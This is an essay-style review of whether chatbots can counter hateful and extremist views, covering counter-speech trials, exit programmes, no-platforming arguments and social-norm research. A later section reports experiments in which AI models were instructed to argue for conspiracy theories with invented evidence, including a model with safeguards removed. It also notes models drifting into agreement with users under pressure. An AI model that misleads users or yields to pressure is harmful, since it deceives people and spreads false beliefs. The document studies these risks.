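Warnings failed in one trial and succeeded in another, so it would be unwise to design a chatbot around any one row of this table. Chung and colleagues similarly concluded in their review of the field that results depend on the speaker, the target of the hate, the strategy and the outcome measured. Some studies found that replies reduced further hate and left targets and bystanders feeling more able to act, while in others replies encouraged more hate.

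Facts are not clearly the best response to hate in public discussions either. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. The least hate followed when people stated an opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. The study did not assign replies at random, so calm opinions may have appeared mostly in discussions that were already calm, although the researchers tried to compare similar ones.

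### Changed attitudes and changed behaviour

These trials measured conduct, while the laboratory experiments mostly measured opinions, which are a poor substitute for it. Bär and colleagues refer to an "intention-behavior gap," meaning that people who say in a survey that they'll be civil do not necessarily behave that way. The Reddit users who promised to do better and then posted much as before may be an example.

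People can also change their behavior without changing their beliefs. A man who deletes a tweet because a stranger mentioned his employer may still hold the same views, though fewer members of the group he insulted will see the post.

In a private chat, a chatbot mostly can't achieve that kind of success because there is no post to delete. A warning about the user's reputation would make little sense and might sound like a threat to report them. A chatbot can still affect what the user thinks and later does elsewhere, but only the Reddit trial followed people from a private conversation with an AI to their later behaviour on the site.

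### How exit programmes work

Some people who voice hateful beliefs belong to a movement built on those beliefs, and exit programmes try to help them leave. Practitioners distinguish deradicalization, which is a change in extremist beliefs, from disengagement, which is leaving the movement or giving up violence. Someone can disengage and still hold many of the old beliefs.

Deradicalization casework draws more on social work than on debate. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) reports that programmes commonly run telephone hotlines and train teachers and other staff to recognize warning signs. Police, social workers and mental health workers then review each case together and recommend support, which may include a mentor (often a social worker or former extremist), counselling for the person or the family, and practical help with welfare. Denmark, for instance, adapted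 a partnership of schools, social services and police that it had used against youth crime since the 1970s.

The mentor first has to earn the person's trust, and only later turns to the ideology or whatever drew the person in. Practitioners agree less about what comes next. *One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) mentions competing theories about the right tone and whether to discuss ideology at all.

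Extremist recruiters also work through trust. They move promising supporters from public pages to private chats, where the recruit makes friends and gains a sense of importance. The user who blames Jews for a lost job may have since joined a far-right group whose members are now the only people who call. If a chatbot refuted the claim about banks, the user would still be unemployed and would have one more reason to fall out with their only friends. A caseworker could help with a job application, speak to an estranged sister, and find somewhere else for the user to spend Friday evenings.

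That reasoning is sensible, but good evidence for it is scarce. Davey and colleagues wrote in 2018 that programmes rarely discuss their scale or results publicly, because the cases are sensitive. The British government reported that more than 300 people had completed Channel, its support scheme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, and had become less vulnerable. It did not explain how it measured vulnerability or whether the improvement lasted. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have improved anyway, and people who complete a programme are likely to be those who already had doubts. Research on gang prevention is considerably stronger.

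### Messages to extremists on Facebook

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, has tried to move this work online by writing privately to people who openly support extremism. Its first pilot, in 2015, used ten former extremists, five from the North American far right and five from British Islamist groups. They had jobs and other commitments, received £100 a month, and often fell behind.

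Researchers identified 154 people, and mentors sent messages to 76 of them. Recipients saw over 60 percent of the messages. Of those who saw one, 59 percent replied or reacted in some other way, such as by blocking the sender. Frenett and Dow report that casual and sentimental messages got replies more than 80 percent of the time, and that personal stories and offers of help without judgment did best. But only about 50 people saw a message, so each comparison may depend on a handful of people.

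Patience helped in one exchange. A person the mentor had approached wrote back, "I don't need no help I like me for me." The mentor did not press the point, and a week later the person wrote again to ask for help.

Davey and colleagues describe a larger trial, funded by Facebook. Software picked out about 7,000 people who seemed to use violent or dehumanizing language on pages that attracted extremists. Researchers reviewed 1,600 of them by hand and selected 814. Former extremists, survivors of attacks and professional counsellors then contacted as many of these as they had time for.

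| Stage | People | Share of those contacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacted | 569 | 100% |
| Replied | 112 | 20% |
| Exchanged five or more messages | 76 | 13% |
| Showed signs of a positive effect | 8 | 1.4% |

The signs were modest, such as people saying the conversation had changed their minds, admitting that their posts might harm others, or asking to continue by phone or face to face. Two in five of those who suggested they had changed their minds stopped posting extremist content publicly, but that is at most three people, and they may have continued in private. There was no control group. Some recipients became aggressive or blocked the sender, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the messages hardened anyone's views.

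Islamists replied more often than the far right did (26 percent versus 16 percent), whereas in the pilot the far right replied more often. Age may explain the gap between the groups, since most of the Islamists were under 30 and most of the far-right group were over 45. Older people may never have noticed the separate inbox where Facebook put messages from strangers.

The mentor with the longest and most promising conversations began by asking about the extremist material, for example "Could you tell me more about what you are sharing", and then gently offered an opposing view. More forceful mentors got replies, but fewer of their conversations seemed to help. Small talk about a shared interest led to no apparent progress, and every conversation that showed signs of a positive effect dealt openly with extremism.

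The mentors did not announce what they were doing, but had to explain the project if asked. This happened seven times, and each time the person broke off contact or turned hostile. The BBC's *Facebook Messenger used to fight extremism* reports that privacy campaigners accused Facebook of straying into surveillance. Their objection would apply more strongly to a company that secretly turned its chatbot into a mentor for users it considered extremist.

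### Plans for chatbots in this work

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has published an article arguing for the use of chatbots to prevent violent extremism. According to the article, websites can identify people and redirect them to help, but their initial interest usually fades. People in the early stages may be ambivalent, defensive or afraid of stigma, and human practitioners are few and often hear of a case late. A chatbot could at least keep the conversation going in the meantime.

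Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up and crisis contractor for OpenAI and Anthropic, is building a tool that would direct users who show violent extremist tendencies to support from both humans and chatbots. The tool was still in development in April 2026, so there were no results to judge.

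ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) tested how chatbots already available to the public respond to extremist ideas. More than half of the mainstream models gave responses that clearly challenged or redirected harmful framing, but about one in 30 of the mainstream models' responses was high-risk, with the potential to contribute to radicalization. AI companions, which companies market as offering humanlike relationships, were riskier than general-purpose models. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a chatbot can copy a mentor's bond with a client, because companions are designed to form bonds.

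### What a chatbot can borrow from casework

A user who claims to an ordinary chatbot that Jews control the banks has already started the conversation. Nobody has to find that user or persuade them to open a message from a stranger, which is where most of ISD's messages failed. The chatbot also answers at once. In the larger Facebook trial, the mentor who replied fastest kept more than 80 percent of conversations going, and people usually stopped responding when replies were slow.

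The best mentor opened by asking about the belief, staying on the subject and disagreeing without scolding, which is also easy to copy. The Reddit trial doesn't contradict this approach, although asking users about a particular comment made more of them hostile. That chatbot contacted users just after moderators had removed the comment. It told them the comment was toxic and asked them to account for it, but a chatbot could ask about the same comment without accusing the user.

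Other parts of the method depend on who the mentor is. Former extremists were the mentors who most often got a reply to their first message, and one recipient looked the sender up online and was struck by their life story. A chatbot has no such past, and none of these trials tested whether a former extremist's published account would work as a substitute.

Help with work, family and friends is even harder for a chatbot to provide. Davey and colleagues think an online conversation alone is unlikely to deradicalize anybody, and they value it mainly as a way to get people to a counsellor or a meeting. A chatbot can suggest a service, as OpenAI's recommended reply about ISIS does. But if the user doesn't call, a chatbot without follow-up has no way to detect that, and there is no caseworker to try again the next week.

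## Whether engagement makes hateful views respectable

A chatbot that talks patiently with a prejudiced user might help that user but still do harm if the conversation makes the prejudice look like a reasonable opinion. The worry is older than chatbots. In the 1970s Britain's National Union of Students barred student unions from inviting the National Front, a fascist party, to speak, under a policy called "no platform". Philosophers have since argued about when such bans are justified and whether answering hateful speech is better than banning it. Their arguments are mostly about public speech, so only some of them apply to a private chat.

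### Debate as a sign that a view deserves debate

Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, begins by distinguishing first-order evidence, which bears on a claim itself, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how people came to believe it and so how reliable they are likely to be. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets £34 and the other £36, each should become less confident in their answer, although neither has found a mistake. If instead the sum is hard and one friend has a doctorate in mathematics, the other should defer.

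An invitation to speak at a university is also higher-order evidence, because the university has chosen that speaker over many others. Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, gives the example of a speaker who denies that the climate is warming. Even if someone in the audience refutes every argument the speaker makes, the invitation is still evidence, because the university still chose the speaker. Facts about the invitation can weaken that evidence, such as a large donation from the speaker. Levy concludes that it can be reasonable not to produce this evidence when it would mislead people.

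The argument depends on speakers being selected. Levy thinks that someone who speaks from a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner gains no credibility, because nobody chose them. A chatbot user is in much the same position. ChatGPT answers anyone who asks it about pasta or tax returns, so getting a reply is no sign that a view deserved one.

If a chatbot sets out "the arguments on both sides" of whether Jews control the banks, it presents the claim as one on which informed people disagree. A user who regards the chatbot as knowledgeable could reasonably conclude that the matter is open. A debunking that begins by calling the claim false avoids this problem.

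Refusing to debate can also mislead people. A reader of Levy's essay objected that banned speakers present themselves as dissidents telling a suppressed truth. Levy accepted that this was a real risk, but pointed out that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just to say they had taken part. Levy thought that whether refusal or debate gives a view more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer might differ from issue to issue. Researchers could test this for chatbots by showing some people a refusal and others a rebuttal, then asking both groups how many experts they think hold the view.

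Another defence of no-platforming appeals to the purpose of universities. Academics constantly judge who is competent to teach or publish, so on this argument they may also turn away speakers who fall short of their discipline's standards. Critics reply that this rule would justify very closed universities and that censors could exploit it. The argument applies poorly to chatbot companies, which have no discipline to protect and whose customers want to talk about everything.

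### Assumptions that nobody challenges

If a user asks, "Why do Jews control the banks?", a chatbot might answer with accurate history about medieval moneylending. That answer would leave the assumption that Jews control the banks unchallenged, even though the chatbot never stated it. The philosopher David Lewis described how everyone in a conversation carries on as though they had agreed to an assumption if nobody objects to it. Rae Langton applied this idea to hateful speech and argued that listeners can block an assumption by making it explicit and rejecting it.

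Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, distinguishes counter-speech that contradicts harmful speech from counter-speech that undermines a speaker's power to do something harmful by speaking. For example, a foreman who tells a new worker, "We don't eat with the Poles here," is trying to set a rule as well as describe one. A colleague who answers "You don't get to decide that" challenges his authority without arguing about Polish people.

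Hateful assumptions can build up through remarks that no one finds shocking. In *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, Cepollaro and Caponetto (2023) compare toxic speech to toxins that accumulate in the body. Their category of toxic speech includes subtle discrimination as well as open hatred. They cite other philosophers who think such speech changes what people believe and what is permissible in a given setting.

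An assumption may also be easier to introduce than to remove. Saying "Jews don't control the banks" still leaves Jews and banks linked in the listener's mind. One response is to describe the world correctly instead of only denying the false description, for instance by explaining who owns the large banks. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, Lepoutre argues that counter-speech, properly understood, protects the dignity of the people under attack better than a ban does. Lepoutre calls this defence pessimistic because counter-speech may fail to block some hateful speech and may block some speech it shouldn't.

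This mechanism works in private as well as in public, since a conversation between two people has assumptions too. The closest experiments with machines involve a robot that asked for details of a destructive request instead of objecting to it. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 Americans a video of a person talking to a humanoid robot in a laboratory. In one version, the person asked the robot to inspect a computer, and it asked which one. In the other, the person asked it to knock over a computer, and it asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one.

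Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, before and after the second exchange. Their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more, a large effect, if they had seen the robot ask which computer to knock over. But Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request could have caused the change, since nobody in the other video asked for anything destructive.

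The follow-up removed that problem. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, had 80 people watch someone ask the robot to steal a cash box. The robot either asked whether to steal the green one or the red one, or said it could not steal either one because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible than people who saw the question did. The data were about 19 times as likely if the refusal lowered these ratings as they were if it made no difference. But participants gave no ratings beforehand, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it.

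These results don't count against questions in general, because the robot's question assumed that it would do as it was told. A chatbot makes a similar mistake if it responds to the claim about Jews with only "Which banks do you mean?" If it needs to ask for the user's reasons, it would be safer to say first that it thinks the claim is false. Asking "What would you expect to see if they didn't control the banks?" is less risky because it treats the claim as something to test. This all goes beyond the evidence, though, because participants were only watching, and they were judging an act that somebody had requested.

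### What people learn they may say

McDonald and Crandall (2015) report in *Social norms and social influence* that the prejudices people admit to match what is socially acceptable almost perfectly, with a correlation as high as 0.96 in one study. If people adjust so closely to what others accept, a tolerant response to one prejudiced remark could encourage others.

Experiments from the 1990s support this. *Reducing the Expression of Racial Prejudice* reports that people expressed stronger antiracist opinions after hearing others condemn racism than after hearing others accept it. Hearing just one person was enough to produce the effect, which appeared in private answers as well as public ones. People who heard others accept racism also expressed weaker antiracist opinions than people who heard no one else's opinion.

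Zitek and Hebl (2007), in *The role of social norm clarity in the influenced expression of prejudice*, describe a similar experiment by Blanchard and colleagues in 1994, and a later one by Monteith and colleagues in which other people's views could make participants less prejudiced but not more. In Zitek and Hebl's own study, 270 women at an American university each heard another student, who was secretly working for the researchers, condemn discrimination against a group, condone it or give no opinion. What the student said influenced the participants both immediately and a month later.

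How much participants were influenced depended on how clear the norm was. Zitek and Hebl had predicted that people would copy others most when they were unsure what was acceptable. In a pretest, students thought the right way to respond was clearest when the group in question was black people and least clear when it was former convicts. By the same logic, a chatbot's tone could matter more for a group whose treatment is disputed than for one that nearly everybody knows not to insult.

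In the best-known study of norms breaking down, *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017) offered Americans a bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. People accepted less often when they expected the surveyor to see their choice. This gap disappeared when the researchers led people to think Donald Trump was more popular, and also when he won the election. In the published version (2020), the researchers conclude that Trump's growing popularity and victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public.

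A second experiment used a game in which one person decides how much money to give another. Participants judged someone less harshly for stating a view they disagreed with if most people around that person shared it. The view's popularity did not make them more lenient towards someone who held it privately.

In these experiments, people learned that a view was popular but did not watch anyone debate it. A chatbot may therefore do most to make a hateful view respectable by saying "Lots of people feel that way", which a developer might easily regard as harmless rapport. Clear disagreement gives the opposite signal, however long the discussion lasts. *Uncovering hidden opinions*, an experiment with an online forum about immigration, found that exposure to hateful posts made people less likely to follow norms against prejudice. Such posts show that other people say these things, whereas a private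 chat contains only the user's remarks and the chatbot's replies.

Private chats still carry some risk, since private answers also changed in the experiments from the 1990s. The robot experiments suggest that people might treat a chatbot's reaction as evidence of what other people accept, but this is an open question. Norms also matter even if nobody's prejudice changes. McDonald and Crandall describe a radio soap opera in Rwanda that showed Hutus and Tutsis getting on well. Listeners became more accepting of marriage between the groups and more tolerant of dissent, although their own attitudes towards the other group stayed the same.

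### Repeating a claim in order to correct it

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, and a familiar opinion can also seem more widespread. Levy cites a paper on this, subtitled "A Repetitive Voice Can Sound Like a Chorus". Even a chatbot that denies in every paragraph that Jews control the banks might therefore make the idea more believable.

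Psychologists used to warn fact-checkers that repeating a myth to correct it could strengthen belief in it, but later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. The experiment on antisemitic theories was a demanding test because it measured belief again after a month, when people could have forgotten the rebuttal and remembered only the claim, and belief was still lower.

That result comes from people who already believed the theory. Someone who has never heard of it has no belief to correct, and may remember the theory after reading the rebuttal. If a pupil asks for help with an essay on the history of banking, a chatbot that brings up six antisemitic theories in order to rebut them may teach the pupil those theories.

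### When the chatbot takes the user's side

In a long, friendly conversation, a chatbot can also drift into agreeing with the user, since models often give up a correct position under repeated pressure. The harm depends partly on how persuasive an agreeing chatbot is. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

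Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either against the theory or for it ("bunking"). The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief started at about 55 out of 100, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance.

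The standard GPT-4o was almost as effective, and it tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. After a conversation full of invented evidence, one participant went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
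| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse. The other three newer models usually complied. All five models in the table now have successors, which may behave differently. The researchers also gave the models permission to invent evidence, except when they told GPT-4o to argue accurately. An ordinary user's chatbot has no such instructions, but an extremist group could write them.

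Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect when promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, without significantly weakening its debunking. In about 15 percent of conversations it ended up not promoting the theory at all, and belief fell. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 percent of the effect it had without the instruction, because it could mislead people with true statements. For a theory about Jewish bankers, a model could name several real Jewish executives and leave out everyone else in the industry, and a check of each sentence would find no errors.

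Participants also preferred the AI that argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgment. In this situation, training a chatbot on user ratings would reward it for misleading people.

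Other results are more reassuring. After the false claims were corrected in another conversation, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is further evidence that rebutting a claim in detail doesn't entrench it, although the correction came immediately and the participants had never been committed believers. Debunking also produced very large changes more often than bunking did, moving 16 percent of people by at least 40 points in the first experiment, compared with 7 percent for bunking.

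The fourth experiment comes closest to testing whether engagement spreads a view. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to publish it. After debunking, the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

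Debunking made people less willing to spread the theory even when it hadn't changed their beliefs. This suggests that discussing a bad idea doesn't generally embolden people to repeat it. However, the posts were only exercises, and the experiment had no group whose chatbot refused to discuss the theory.

### Shared chats and public replies

A user can share only part of a private conversation. While debunking a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds, a chatbot might honestly concede that the family once dominated European banking. The user could then post a screenshot of that sentence alone, captioned "Even the AI admits it". Creationists who wanted to say they had debated a scientist needed only the debate, not a concession. A chatbot can make selective cropping harder by putting each concession and its rebuttal in the same sentence.

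A chatbot with its own social media account raises the problem of selection again. If it answers whenever somebody tags it, users still select themselves, though its replies may bring hateful posts to new readers. If a company sends its bot to find hateful posts and argue against them, the company chooses which of millions of posts deserve an answer, which is closer to an invitation.

Staying silent in public is also risky, because bystanders may take it for tolerance. In *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, Howard asks who should answer hateful speech, what they have to do, and why it is fair to demand it of them. People who answer can be insulted for hours. A bot doesn't suffer from abuse, so it could take over some of that work.

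But thousands of automated accounts would create a new problem even if everything they wrote were true. People judge what is acceptable to say partly by how many others seem to agree, as participants did in the experiments on Trump's popularity. If nobody can tell how many of the accounts opposing a view belong to people, their number no longer shows how many people oppose it, and those who hold the view have a good reason to dismiss that number.

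### Changing a mind uninvited

The opposite objection is that a chatbot should not try to change anyone's views. A user who complains about immigrants while asking for help with a cover letter has asked only for help with the letter. More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies supply most of it, so even a slight push in one direction could affect an election. The models can also argue persuasively for either side, so users have reason to be wary of a chatbot that tries to persuade them, whatever view it promotes.

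How strong this objection is depends on the chatbot's method. When it states facts openly, users can check them and disagree, and debunking works about as well when the chatbot isn't instructed to persuade. Stories and appeals to values are harder to judge. One test is whether the chatbot could explain what it was doing without spoiling the effect or offending the user. It could say "I'm telling you who owns the banks because I think you're mistaken," but probably not "I'm mentioning your faith because people with your personality respond to that."

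Some of the research could be called partisan, because several experiments on attitudes toward immigrants and transgender people counted more support for particular policies as a success, alongside lower prejudice. Someone who likes immigrants but wants less immigration would count as a failure on the policy questions. OpenAI's 2025 rule against political persuasion tailored to a particular person reflects a similar concern.

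If a user blames Jewish bankers for the loss of their job and asks for a cover letter, writing the letter without comment leaves the claim unchallenged, which isn't neutral either. The chatbot could instead disagree in one sentence, offer to explain why, and write the letter. The user could then decline the discussion, much as participants in the experiments could decline to take part.

### Hateful views and contested ones

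All of this assumes that someone can tell a hateful view from a merely unpopular one. *Not up for debate*, an article about no-platforming, describes an issue as epistemically settled when empirical evidence and cogent arguments support only one side. By that standard, it is settled that Jews don't control the banks, but how many immigrants a country should admit is not settled, because the answer depends on values as well as evidence.

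Whether immigrants commit more crime than other people depends on the country, the group of immigrants and the kind of crime, so an honest reply may have to include figures that some readers will find unflattering. If a chatbot denied an accurate statistic to protect a group, a user who looked it up would stop trusting the chatbot on anything else.

People also disagree about which questions are settled. One of Levy's readers pointed out that believers in biological races say the evidence supports them but is suppressed for political reasons. Levy replied that a question doesn't need reopening just because someone disputes the answer. That seems right, since otherwise nothing could ever be settled. But someone still has to decide which questions are closed, and for a chatbot that is usually the company that makes it.

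Companies can't safely let public opinion decide which views their chatbots treat as prejudiced. McDonald and Crandall describe a theory that people call a negative attitude "prejudice" mainly when its target group is gaining acceptance but hasn't fully won it. In polls cited by Zitek and Hebl, the share of American adults who thought homosexual relations should be legal rose from 32 percent in 1986 to 60 percent in 2003. A chatbot that followed the majority in 1986 would have treated hostility to gay people as a mainstream opinion.

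It may work better to look at what a sentence is about. "Immigration should be halved" proposes a policy, while "immigrants are parasites" degrades people. A chatbot can reject the second without taking a position on the first. This doesn't settle every case. In arguments about transgender people, the same sentence often sounds to one side like a claim about biology or the rules of a sport and to the other like a denial of who transgender people are.

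A chatbot that treats a contested view as hateful insults the user and takes a political side. If it treats a hateful view as contested, it adds to that view's legitimacy and harms people who aren't in the conversation.

### The people the prejudice is about

Jews, immigrants and gay people sometimes type the same words into chatbots as the people who dislike them. A Jewish user might write, "My colleague says Jews control the banks. What do I say to him?" This user needs facts that debunk the claim. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject doesn't provide them, and one that condemns any message containing the claim scolds a user who is trying to answer it.

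A reply that suits a prejudiced user may still upset the people they are prejudiced against. "I understand why you'd wonder about that" could keep a hostile user talking, but a Jewish reader who saw it in a shared chat might feel that the chatbot had treated their good name as open to debate. Deep canvassers make a similar trade-off when they let a voter's insult pass in the hope of changing the voter's mind later. Lepoutre's concern with dignity suggests instead judging a reply by whether it upholds the equal standing of the people under attack, even if the user never changes.

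The two standards need not conflict. A chatbot can be warm about a lost job while being blunt about the theory. Researchers could test this by showing Jewish readers successful debunking conversations and asking which replies they find acceptable. Their answers would probably vary, as in any large group, and some might happily accept an irritating sentence if it helped someone stop hating Jews.

Telling real people's stories also raises a question of consent. An immigrant who lets a charity's canvassers tell their story at the door knows roughly who will hear it and how. If a chatbot told the same story to thousands of hostile strangers, some would mock it, and the immigrant might come across screenshots of the mockery.
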